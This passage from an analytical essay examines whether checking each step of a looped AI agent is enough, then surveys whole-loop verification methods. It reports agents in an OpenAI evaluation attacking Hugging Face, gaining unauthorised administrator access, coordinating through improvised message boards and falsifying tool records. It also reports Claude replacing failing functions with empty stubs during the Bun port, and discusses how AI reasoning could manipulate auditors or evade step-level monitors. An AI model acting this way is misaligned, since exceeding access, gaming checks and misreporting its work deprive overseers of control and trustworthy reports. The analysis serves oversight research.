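Much of the search was therefore aimed at an evaluator that existed only in the agents' reasoning and messages. Unlike in the 20-bit example, reading the real scoring program would have been misleading, since it would have suggested that the agents had no reason to attack anyone.

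### What a single entry revealed

The agents' stated reasoning often revealed the misconduct. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". A monitor that read this reasoning one step at a time could have flagged the misconduct without any theory of how loops behave.

Wijk and colleagues found messages and fragments of reasoning difficult to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. Agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something worth sharing. An inspector who read one agent's reasoning to learn why it had joined might have found nothing more specific than that, but the history of the board showed how the project had grown out of earlier attempts to understand the scorer.

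Even the record of a single action could be false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the record of their tool actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but more thorough falsification would be harder to find.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the pattern earlier. According to the company's technical report, agents were leaving one another notes by the middle of May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents using an improvised message board, and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, an outage led to the discovery that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. OpenAI repaired the weakness and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but its incident-response leaders had not understood what the communication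 between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

This looks like an organisation inspecting each step separately and treating each alert as a separate fault. That is only part of the explanation, because unauthorised administrator access is alarming even without context.

The repair on 6 July also erased the old message board, but agents built a new one within about two days. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create such boards since at least May. Deleting the messages may therefore have removed one form of carried state but left another, the tendency to create boards, in the model's weights. Neither report establishes this, and agents with impossible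 tasks and a shared service might have reinvented the board anyway.

The investigators had unusually good access, including to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI set the terms. It could remove non-public information from their account, and they could not run new tests on the research model. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents in training. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a formal start date of 26 June, but almost everything they reviewed was from 7 July or later. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

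### Porting Bun to another language

The same cycle can produce something useful when the feedback is good. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and until 2026 most of it was written in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. He ran about 50 looped workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude at once. In a typical loop, one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

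Sumner writes that none of the code worked after the first translation. At one point, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The workflow saved them to a file and divided them among the copies, and later loops did the same with failing tests. Two days after the first run on the project's automatic test system, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. A copy fixing one error needed no plan for the whole of Bun, because the remaining failures determined what to fix next. This fits Flint's broad sense of optimisation more clearly than it fits search, since the loops repaired a single draft and did not choose among complete alternatives.

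Some problems came from actions that are harmless in isolation. Early on, one copy ran a command that programmers working alone often use to set aside unfinished changes. Because several copies shared the same files, they disrupted one another's work. Sumner changed the workflow to forbid such commands.

Claude also took a shortcut in the loop. When asked to make the code compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. A reader could see this in a single edit, especially because the workarounds often came with long comments. Sumner, who was reading the outputs, told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He preferred to correct the loop instead of the code because one change to the loop would affect everything it produced afterwards.

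The later evaluator was much harder to pass with empty functions. Bun's tests contain over a million individual checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they could run unchanged on the new version. No test was skipped or deleted, and Sumner checked that they were running. Even so, the team at Bun knows of 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one, a copy had entered 64 as a temporary value where the original used 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper number. The line was easy to understand and the comment was sensible, but no later phase made the change. The number of file names that Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

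Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a version number supporting the claim that it already uses the new Bun. This is evidence that the port was good enough to ship, but not that the loops were necessary. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port, which cost about $165,000 in model usage, but nobody had engineers do it for comparison.

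### Planning inside a single call

In all these records, it is hard to separate what the loop did from what the model did in one call. A model can write out several options, compare them and choose one before it acts. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent considered a risky experiment on the scorer. It estimated that the experiment could help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20%, so it dropped the idea. This was a small search in the strict sense, and it took place in the agent's reasoning before any action produced feedback.

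Reece (2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's technical report stating that some agents pursued riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. More reasoning effort could mean more rounds of action, longer reasoning within each round, or both. Separating their effects would require running the same model with the number of actions fixed and the amount of reasoning varied, and then the reverse. Even then, the written reasoning might leave out some of the computation that determined the agent's choice.

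The Bun port gives a partial answer for one task. Although the model had the original code, a detailed guide and two reviewers for every file, the first complete translation didn't run. The compiler and the tests must have supplied much of the missing information, but a model may have fully planned each repair within one call.

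## Arguments over whether checking every step is enough

In both the Hugging Face attack and the Bun port, someone who read the right step at the right time could have seen that something was wrong. This suggests a simple policy of having a person or a trusted program approve every step of a loop. The policy has serious defenders, and much of the disagreement with them is about what approving a step establishes.

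### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun state the case clearly in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which they wrote in 2022 for Ought, a machine-learning lab. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end are outcome-based systems, which developers optimise as a whole and judge by their final results. At the other end are process-based systems, which follow a breakdown of the task that people can understand, with people directly supervising the reasoning steps.

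People already trust many things because of the process that produced them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no record of similar telescopes. Ought wants people to be able to trust AI systems in the same way, for two reasons. First, good data on results is expensive or impossible to get for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead. Second, a system that developers optimise for a measure of success will eventually have an incentive to game that measure, whereas a system whose parts people chose for understandable reasons may not. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction".

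Giving a system's parts sensible names does not make the system transparent. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of the world. But its developers trained all its components together to predict reward, so nothing forces that component to represent the game in a way people could follow.

The main technical problem is therefore to divide a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. The hope that thinking in general can be divided this way is called *factored cognition*. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that people's reasoning can be split into episodes of a few minutes with limited communication between them. A system could do the dividing itself, since dividing a task is another short task. Ought built its research assistant, Elicit, on the principle of supervising the reasoning, and Elicit runs literature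 reviews as programs that combine language-model calls.

The same reasoning favours agents that think in readable text. Ought wants to limit both uninterpretable computation and the uninterpretable state carried between steps. An agent that can carry information forward only in plain English has less room to build up plans or knowledge that its overseers can't follow. Looped language models, by contrast, do more computation between one readable token and the next.

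### What an approval explains

The most ambitious version of the argument is that checking every step rules out hidden goals. If a person approves each step for reasons they understand, those reasons seem to account for the step and leave nothing for a hidden goal to explain.

Checking every step may not be enough, because the reasons for approving a step usually allow several different actions. Suppose eight actions would pass review at every step. Over 100 steps, there are then 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible runs made up entirely of approved steps. The reviewer's reasons explain why each step in a run was acceptable, but not why that run occurred instead of one of the others. Whatever chose among the eight actions each time could have been steering towards something.

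Ought describes a system with this structure, an AI that advises on business decisions. The process-based version imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. In an intermediate version, a predictor that nobody can interpret chooses among several actions that look about equally good, using its forecast of some long-term measure. Each choice only breaks a tie, but hundreds of them could move the company far towards whatever raises the forecast. Stuhlmüller and Byun think that small amounts of outcome-based optimisation would probably be acceptable. In a loop, though, the amount depends on the number of tie-breaks as well as how much each one seems to matter.

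### The missing premise

The inference from safe steps to a safe run starts from two premises:

1. Every step is harmless.
2. The run consists of nothing but these steps.

Checking that each step is harmless shows that the whole run is harmless only if adding a harmless step to a harmless run always gives a harmless run.

Whether checking every step is enough depends on what "harmless" means. If it means sending nothing over the network, checking every step is enough, because a run sends nothing if none of its steps do. The same is true of any outright ban on a kind of action, provided the check recognises every form the action can take. But if "harmless" means doing the owner no noticeable harm, every step may pass and the run still fail, because a thousand unnoticeable harms may add up to an obvious one.

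Stuhlmüller and Byun write that for many tasks people understand both the pieces of work and how to combine them, and that programmers reason about what each function does and how the functions fit together. Their argument for trusting a process therefore includes an account of how the steps combine. It becomes invalid when an overseer supervises the steps without that account.

### Four ways for the inference to fail

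The aim of a process can be held in the state it carries from one step to the next. For example, an assistant might carry out the next line of a to-do list, where the lines include buying a rope ladder and finding out when the neighbours will be away. Each errand is harmless, but whoever wrote the list may be planning a surprise party or a burglary, and an overseer can't tell which from the rule "do the next line". The clearest evidence is the universal Lag system, in which every rule is known but the result depends on the starting string.

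Selection can also happen outside the step, and then the second premise is false. A scaffold's run includes the candidates it discarded and the rule it used to choose among them. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, for example, a tree search kept a table of stored answers and discarded a genuine compiler from the same run because the table scored higher.

Small tolerances can accumulate. Suppose a reviewer accepts any edit that makes a document at most 1% worse, on the grounds that nobody could reliably detect a smaller loss. If 100 edits each make it 1% worse, the document keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its quality, even though the reviewer applied the rule correctly every time. A reviewer who compared each version with the original and allowed a total loss of 10% would have rejected the eleventh edit.

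The direction of the errors matters too. If each edit were equally likely to make the document 1% better or 1% worse, its quality after 100 edits would typically be within about 10% of where it started. A fall to 37% requires something that makes every edit err in the same direction, such as a slightly biased evaluator. The closest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, where human ratings fell in the last round of plausible rewrites by GPT-3.5, but five rounds are too few to show a steady decline.

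Ought's own example contains a loop where this could happen. To find out whether iron supplements would help, a person clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards those that are off topic or badly done, and summarises the rest. If no studies are left, the person relaxes the question and searches again. A question about a healthy adult who feels tired might become one about tired adults in general, then one about people with anaemia. Each question closely resembles the one before. But the loop stops as soon as some studies remain, so it tends to end on a question that researchers have studied, which may not be the one the person asked.

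Stuhlmüller and Byun call the process far from great, and they include a check on whether the people in each study resemble the person asking. That check will stop the drift if it always refers to the actual person, but not if it refers to the latest version of the question.

The search may appear only in the order in which things happen. A buyer who sends the same letter to ten suppliers and signs with the first to reply has selected for speed, but someone who checked all ten letters would find nothing about speed to approve or reject. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes arises in the same way, because a short route usually connects before a long one.

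### A tree of people answering small questions

The examples so far involve a designer's rule or a trained network, but it is harder to say whether a goal-directed process could arise among steps that well-meaning people carry out. The usual setting for this question is HCH, an idealised system in which a person has a short time to answer a question and may pass smaller questions to other people, who may do the same. The name is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". If each person passes on ten questions, a tree with ten levels below the first person contains about 11 billion people.

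HCH matters for *iterated amplification*, a proposal to train an AI to imitate a person helped by copies of the AI, then repeat the process with the improved AI. Paul Christiano writes in *Towards formalizing universality* that the alignment of this scheme largely depends on whether HCH is "ascription universal". Roughly, this means HCH is better informed than any particular simpler computation. For instance, if a computation inside the tree were deliberately producing a misleading answer, the tree as a whole would have to be able to detect this.

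In a companion essay, Christiano considers whether HCH could contain malicious optimisation, even though the people in it are trustworthy, because ideas could evolve as they pass through the tree. Suppose that a note attached to a question leads each reader to attach it to two of the ten questions they pass on. Thirty levels down, about a billion people receive it, while a note that readers attach to only one question reaches one person at that level. The notes that are common deep in the tree will therefore be those that people tend to copy, even though nobody chose them for that reason. Some of these notes could also affect the answers that are passed back up.

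Christiano worries that in a tree of, say, 10¹⁰⁰ people, this kind of selection would be much stronger than the natural selection that produced human beings. This isn't obvious from the tree's size alone. With ten questions per person, the tree has only about 100 levels, so an idea has about 100 generations in which to improve on its way down, whereas evolution had vastly more. A huge population provides many variants but little time to build on them. On the other hand, people can improve ideas deliberately, which evolution can't. The argument shows that this could happen, but nobody has run anything like HCH at a scale that would test it.

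*Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* raises the more basic objection that analysing a scheme like HCH requires a model of people as agents with limited computing power, and that there was no available model under which such a scheme would work. The lack of a suitable model also makes it hard to say how likely the tree is to go wrong.

Comparisons with real organisations don't settle the matter either. Companies and governments often pursue ends that none of their members intended, which suggests that large groups of people answering small questions might do the same. But much of this comes from competition for money, promotion and scarce staff. An idealised tree would lack that competition because it has no careers and no shortage of people, though the people in it would still copy persuasive ideas.

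Christiano's remedy is to have a second version of HCH examine the transcript of a computation. It treats the transcript as untrusted, looks for the best argument that something in it is wrong, and decides whether that argument justifies rejecting the answer. It does this three times and follows the majority. If each check fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail about three times in ten billion. The vote offers much less protection if the same transcript would mislead every checker, which is a serious limitation when the threat is an idea that has spread because it persuades people.

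This remedy is a reason not to rely on each question being modest. Christiano's programme depends more than most on dividing work into small pieces, yet even its safeguard involves examining a record of many pieces to see how they fit together.

### Thinking inside a step

Steven Byrnes raises a different worry in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. He considers an AI that runs an engineering project by repeatedly thinking for a while, printing a proposed step and carrying it out, while people audit a random sample of the printouts. Byrnes objects that treating the printouts as a record of what the AI is doing confuses "a plan and a hope". The plan is what the developers do when they train and run the system, and the hope is that the printouts describe the only process that matters. The AI might have spent its thinking time on a scheme of its own.

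Byrnes later concluded that he had misunderstood one version of the proposal, by the writer Holden Karnofsky. In that version, the AI may think unobserved for five hours before it proposes to send an email, as long as it can't reach the internet or other people during that time. The safeguard is that developers reward the AI for how good its proposal looks to auditors before anyone carries it out, and never for what happens afterwards. A newer name for this approach is MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The auditors may consider the distant future, but training doesn't reward the AI for arranging its own future success.

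Byrnes accepts that training on approval in advance solves one problem with training on results. If an agent happens to acquire money or influence during a task and scores better because of it, training on results will strengthen the habit. But he expects training on approval to reward persuasive printouts, and thinks the AI's explanations could turn into manipulation wherever auditors can't check them.

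He also expects such an AI to develop preferences about the distant future. It has to anticipate consequences to predict what an auditor will think of a proposal, and an AI that cared about those consequences would usually do well in audits. Training would then reinforce the preference along with the good proposals. The preference might become noticeable only in an unfamiliar situation, when it could be too late to correct.

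His other objection concerns the effort that auditing takes. Suppose that an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor can't tell without knowing a great deal about the design so far. Finding the email reasonable isn't enough, because thousands of other emails would be reasonable too. If the AI aims only for approval, the auditor has to pick out the proposal that would advance the project, which in the limit means redoing much of the work.

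This is the problem of the eight acceptable actions applied to usefulness. If an audit can't distinguish useful steps from merely reasonable ones, something else determines which steps the AI takes. That may be the AI's own aims, if it has any. If it cares only about passing the next audit, the project may make no progress.

Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn by a form of reinforcement learning with an internal model of the world, and he tells readers who expect something more like AutoGPT, an early scaffold for language-model agents, to form their own opinion. The agents in the deployment records are closer to AutoGPT, so his predictions about long-term preferences are weaker evidence about those agents. His point about the auditor's missing context applies to both kinds of AI, because the auditor has the same amount to catch up on after a long run however the developers trained the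 model.

### Parts, glue and stories

Alex Flint has asked how people come to trust the things they build. He contrasts *search*, which tries many candidates and keeps those that score well, with *design*, which alternates between building something and reorganising it into parts that people can describe. A well-designed part comes with a simple and accurate story about it. For example, a driver can use a car's engine with the help of the owner's manual, and an engineer can open the engine and find smaller parts with their own stories.

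Flint's example is a neural network that sorts lists of whole numbers. Even if it passed every test, he would not rely on it where one mistake could kill someone, because there are always longer lists and larger numbers that nobody has tried. He would want to understand the network piece by piece. One reader replied that it would be better not to build a system in which a single wrong output is catastrophic. That is good advice for occasional errors, but it doesn't help when every output is acceptable and the trouble comes from their accumulation.

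Flint bases trust on understanding the parts, but his definition of a comprehensible artefact also limits the "glue" that holds the parts together at each level, so that a person can understand it too. In a loop, the glue is the instruction to repeat, the selection rule and the stopping rule, so checking only the steps would leave it out.

Limiting the amount of glue doesn't limit what it does. The four-word instruction "repeat until nothing changes" turns the grid's local rule into a search for short routes. Another reader of Flint's essay pointed out that an ordinary neural network also consists of parts anyone can understand, namely simple multiplications and a simple function applied to the results. A careless definition of comprehensibility would therefore count every network as comprehensible.

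In his reply to Flint, Christiano goes further and asks whether an artefact works because of its story or because an evaluation selected it. If a search looks for a model and a helpful story at the same time, the story still isn't the reason the model works, and the result might be about as unsafe as a model with no story. Similarly, when an agent explains its steps and an evaluator has selected both the action and the explanation, a reader may understand and accept the explanation without learning why the action was selected.

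### What the replies secure

Defenders of step-checking can answer that if the carried state contains the aim, people should read that state too. This works in principle when the state is text, because an overseer has a fair chance of finding an explicit target, such as a line in a file. But reading the text won't reveal a selection rule that sits outside it. Someone also has to understand what the text means for later steps, which OpenAI's incident-response leaders failed to do with their agents' readable notes.

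The strongest reply is that reviewers should look ahead before endorsing a step. The reviewer of the 100 edits could ask what the document will be like if the edits continue, and keep a running total of the losses. The person researching iron could ask whether the next version of the question is still the original one. This reply supplies the missing premise, but it gives up per-step inspection because the reviewer now has to model what the repetition does. It also faces the problem Byrnes raised about the resources required, and no method of looking ahead will always succeed for loops that can compute anything.

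Ought suggests that a system could do some of this itself. One component might propose adjusting another to improve the overall results, even though the change makes the system harder to understand. An evaluator inside the system would reject the proposal for breaking the rule that every component must have a clear role of its own. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this assumes a fairly bright line between components that have such a role and components that don't. Without that line, the evaluator, like the reviewer with the 1% allowance, might approve a hundred changes that each blur a role slightly.

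Short loops limit how much can accumulate. Five edits that each lose 1% leave about 95% of the quality, and a person can read all five. But a short loop can still select strongly, as when a program draws 1,000 answers at once and keeps the one with the highest score. A series of short loops that share a file is also, in effect, one long loop. The message board, for example, outlasted the agents that had written on it. A limit on rounds therefore needs to be combined with limits on the number of candidates and on what carries over from one loop to the next.

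The last reply is that a step that hides its own planning was never transparent, and this is correct. Someone who saw only the final email after five hours of hidden thinking couldn't say what the AI would have proposed in other circumstances, so Byrnes's example isn't a counterexample to the claim that transparent steps are safe. The four failures above still apply, because they can all occur when every step is transparent.

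The reply also makes the claim apply to far fewer systems, because by the same standard most calls to a capable language model aren't transparent either. Byrnes says that if each step contained only a small amount of uninterpretable processing, he would no longer worry about a hidden plan but would doubt that the system could do much useful work. This is his judgement about future AI, and Ought's programme is partly a bet that he is wrong. Until someone builds a capable agent from such small steps, "checking every step" will usually mean reading one output at a time.

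## Methods that examine the loop as a whole

Reading a loop's outputs one at a time doesn't show the effect of repetition. Some methods account for this effect by proving a statement about every possible run, while others change something in an actual run and measure what happens afterwards.

### Loop invariants

The oldest of these methods is the loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every repetition. *Loop invariants* (2012) traces the method back to the computer scientists Floyd and Hoare. A person can show that the statement holds for any number of repetitions by checking two conditions, which *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* (2009) calls initiation and consecution. Initiation means that the statement is true before the loop starts. Consecution means that if the statement is true before a repetition, it is still true afterwards.

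For the grid, the statement is:

*After k ticks, every open square within k moves of the goal holds its shortest distance to the goal, and every other open square holds infinity.*

Before the first tick, k is 0. Only the goal itself is within 0 moves of the goal, and it holds 0, so the statement is true.

Now suppose it is true after k ticks, and take any square other than the goal. Let d be its distance from the goal. At least one neighbour is d − 1 moves from the goal, and none is closer.

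- If d is at most k + 1, the closest neighbour already holds d − 1 and no neighbour holds less. The rule adds 1 and writes d, which is correct.
- If d is more than k + 1, every neighbour is more than k moves away and holds infinity. The square therefore holds infinity after the tick, which is also correct.

A square with no path to the goal has only neighbours with no path, so it stays at infinity. The statement is therefore true after k + 1 ticks and, by induction, after any number of ticks.

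This invariant explicitly describes the breadth-first search. But the rule refers only to neighbours and the number 1, so a reader has to come up with "shortest distance to the goal" on their own.

Guessing an inductive invariant is hard because a statement can be true throughout every run and still fail consecution. In the open grid, the start never holds a number below 4. To prove this by induction, we would have to consider every state in which the start holds at least 4, including one in which its right-hand neighbour holds 1. The next tick would then write 2 at the start. No run from infinity reaches that state, but the statement about the start doesn't rule it out. The proof requires a stronger statement about all the squares, that none ever holds less than its distance. This statement passes consecution because the neighbours of a square at distance d then all hold at least d − 1.

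*Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* explains that proving any but the most trivial programs correct requires extra information from the user, and that loops are the most crucial part. Language models may be able to supply some of this information. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a model proposes a certificate, and an automatic solver or the proof assistant Lean checks it. One problem is to verify that a ten-dimensional Hopfield network, a kind of recurrent network, never leaves a given set of states. A wrong certificate does little harm because the checker rejects it.

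A successful proof covers every run that begins in a permitted state, which no amount of testing can do, but it doesn't cover other runs. When someone adds a wall to the settled grid, the start still holds 4 although its distance is now 6, so the invariant is false at that moment and we can't use it to determine whether the loop will recover. If we fail to find an invariant, the statement may be false, or its proof may need a stronger claim that nobody has found. By Rice's theorem, no automatic method can settle every such case.

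### Ranking functions

An invariant doesn't show that a loop ends, so programmers use a *ranking function* to prove that it does. The function assigns each state a non-negative whole number that decreases with every repetition. If the number starts at 9, the loop can run at most nine times.

In the settled grid, the number under the traveller falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the trip must end, and it can only end at the goal. The numbers that the ticks computed are therefore a proof that the traveller will arrive.

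For the ticks, we can count the squares that still hold infinity. In the open grid this count goes 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0. It has to fall at every tick until it reaches 0, because the path from any remaining square to the goal includes a square at exactly the next distance. The sixth tick changes nothing, so an instruction to repeat until nothing changes would stop there.

The search for a hidden 20-bit string has no such guarantee. The number of wrong bits never rises, but it stays the same whenever the program undoes a flip, so it isn't a ranking function. The loop finishes with probability 1 and takes about 59 flips on average, but no fixed number of flips is always enough.

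For any agent with a limit on model calls, the number of calls left is a ranking function. It proves that the agent will stop, but not that it will finish its task first, and the count restarts when a new agent continues from the old one's notes.

### Bounding every state a controller can reach

Engineers face a version of this problem when a neural network steers a physical system. The network reads the system's state and sets the controls, the system moves, and the cycle repeats. *Closed-loop verification* analyzes the network and the system together, because tests of the network alone can't establish that the combination stays safe. It takes a set of starting states and calculates where the system could be after each step. If the resulting *reachable set* never overlaps the unsafe states, no run from those starting states is unsafe.

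Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so verification tools compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them.

The extra room accumulates with each step. Suppose each step turns a point by 45 degrees around the centre of a square, and the point starts somewhere in the square. After eight steps, every point is back where it began. A tool that stores only upright boxes must draw a new box around the tilted square after the first step, and this box is 1.41 times as wide as the square. The next step turns the whole box, including the corners that no point can reach. After eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the true set, and after 50 steps it is more than 33 million times as wide.

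Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, attribute this growth, known as the wrapping effect, to repeatedly taking over-approximations of over-approximations. The remedy is to unroll the loop. Instead of bounding one step T times, a tool can bound a single graph that contains T copies of the step (*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, 2025). In the example, the eight turns combined leave every point where it started, so the box doesn't grow. But the graph gets larger with every step, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names scalability as the main difficulty.

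Rober and How compared the options on a simulated robot that had to avoid two obstacles for 52 steps. Unrolling the whole run exhausted the computer's memory. Splitting the starting states into 648 pieces and bounding each one step by step worked, but it took 540 seconds and all 32 gigabytes of memory. Their own method took about 9 seconds. It computes quick one-step bounds, and recalculates a box of possible states over several steps together only if that box touches an obstacle, since a loose bound does no harm elsewhere.

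*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four such tools did in an annual friendly competition. The 12 benchmarks used networks with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems was essentially the same as in 2025. One of the larger benchmarks is a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables and 50 control steps. One tool verified it in 33 seconds, and another took 58 minutes after splitting the starting states into 1,024 pieces. A third could verify it only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each direction.

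No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem with just four state variables. Simulated runs looked stable, but one tool's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the unusual shape of the safety requirement. They also suggest that frequent control steps loosen the bounds. This may be why most tools failed on the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, where the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps.

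In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) unroll the network and the physics into one graph and, where the bounds are too loose, split it into cases. On the 2025 benchmarks, with time divided into discrete steps, their tool solved 10 of 12 problems, while the best competitor solved eight. For four of those 10, the safety requirement was false and solving meant only computing the reachable set. The tool failed on the quadrotor and docking problems. It still reports axis-aligned boxes, and Akinwande and colleagues think this is why it did worse than its closest rival on vehicles that turn.

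One small benchmark shows why the analysis should include the loop. A network has to bring a pendulum into a certain range of angles and keep it there. Three of the tools in the competition proved that it does so when it updates its control every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool models the network as acting continuously, and in that model the network fails. Akinwande and colleagues found that it also fails in their discrete version. The weights are the same in all three cases, so examining them more closely would not show which result applies to a given pendulum.

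All these results concern a fixed number of steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, argues that closed-loop verifiers can't give guarantees for an unlimited number of steps because their errors compound. The alternative is a *barrier certificate*, a loop invariant for a physical system, which marks out a set of states that no step can leave. In the turning-square example, every point stays the same distance from the centre, so every run stays within the circle through the corners forever.

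Closed-loop verification establishes which states a run can reach, whatever mechanism the controller uses, but it doesn't show whether that mechanism is search. It requires a precise description of the environment and of what counts as unsafe. The Sokoban network carries at least 9,600 numbers from one tick to the next, compared with 12 for the quadrotor, though the rules of Sokoban are at least known. For a coding agent, someone would also have to specify how files, other programs and people respond to each action.

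### Tracing causes through an unrolled run

When researchers cannot find a proof, they can experiment on runs of the loop. In an unrolled run, each repetition has its own copy of the state, so they can change a value in one copy and follow the effects through later ones.

The grid shows how the timing of a measurement can mislead. After tick 3, the square to the right of the start holds 3. If someone replaces this 3 with infinity, the start receives infinity instead of 4 at tick 4, and the traveller has no route. But tick 4 also restores the 3, and after tick 5 the whole grid matches an undisturbed run. An experimenter who checked the start at tick 4 would conclude that the 3 was essential, while one who checked only the settled grid would conclude that it had no effect.

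If changing a value alters later states, that is good evidence that the value was a cause in that run. If later states stay the same, the value may be irrelevant, the loop may have corrected the change, or the same information may have arrived by another path.

### Causal influence between sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this idea to written reasoning, where each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

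One method measures a sentence's influence by having the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, it keeps only the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning. It then measures how far the distribution of final answers differs between the two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of continuations reach a certain answer with the sentence and 30% without it, and that all the others reach the same alternative answer. The difference is then about 0.58 nats. It would be 0 if the sentence had no effect on the distribution.

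Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or backtrack had more influence than sentences that calculate. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and has it answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. This is probably because a calculation supplies the answer, even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost inevitable.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, its chance of eventually answering correctly declines. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately at that point does not reveal this change, because it has not yet done the conversion.

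Bogdan and colleagues also tested direct links between sentences by blocking the model's attention to one sentence and measuring how its predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated with those from the repeated continuations in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and the continuations are noisy. With correlations this low, the two methods can still give quite different results for any particular pair of sentences.

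If replacing a sentence changes the answers, the sentence influenced where the run went. A score near zero is harder to interpret because the model might have reached the same point by another path, a problem that Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge they haven't fully dealt with. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. The sample is small and consists of problems chosen because the outcome was uncertain, so single sentences may matter less on problems where the model nearly always succeeds or fails.

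The same design would suit tool-using agents, but it takes a lot of computation and work. A hundred continuations for each sentence of 20 solutions comes to nearly 300,000. An agent's run also changes files and other systems, and the experimenter would have to restore all of them before every continuation. Restoring them is possible in a closed test environment but not after an attack on a live service. In their replays, Pelleriti and colleagues avoided this work by repeating single model calls and not the rest of the run.

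### Reading the carried state

A probe applied at every repetition can show a plan forming, but it detects only what it was trained to detect, and that information may not affect the system's behaviour. In their 2024 study of the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which box the agent would push next. It scored 74 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, but editing the activations it had identified changed the agent's action as intended only 5.5% of the time. The team later concluded that their probes had put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

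Editing the planned direction of a box worked in 49% of cases on average. The rate rose to 82% when the experimenters tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Edits seemed to fail when they would have left a box stuck, which could mean that the network checks a plan before acting on it. Taufeeque and colleagues also offer a less interesting explanation, that they edited only one square and left contradictory information on the others.

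A probe that finds nothing shows only that a simple classifier couldn't extract that piece of information from that part of the network. The information may be elsewhere, or in a form the classifier can't decode.

### Changing the repetitions, the goal and the memory

Varying the number of repetitions tests whether a system uses them. Better results with more repetitions don't show that the system is searching, because filling in a maze's dead ends and keeping a running total also benefit from more repetitions. A system that doesn't improve may have found a good answer and then lost it in a later repetition.

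A more specific test is to move the apparent goal and see whether behaviour follows. If it does, the system is retargetable, and the experimenter has probably found what sets its target. The test works best when the direct way is blocked. In the grid, the goal is straight below the start, behind the wall. A traveller that always reduced its straight-line distance to the goal would follow a moved goal across open ground but get stuck here. Even so, following the goal around an obstacle doesn't prove that the system compares routes. The maze network of Bansal and colleagues corrected its route when they moved the end of the maze, but dead-end filling would have done the same.

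If behaviour doesn't follow the change, the system may have no such goal, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Someone who moved the grid's 0 without its label would wrongly conclude that the grid has no target. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were concerned with a check on their records that OpenAI never ran. Changing the real scorer might have had little effect on them, even though they might have responded strongly to a change in the benchmark's published description.

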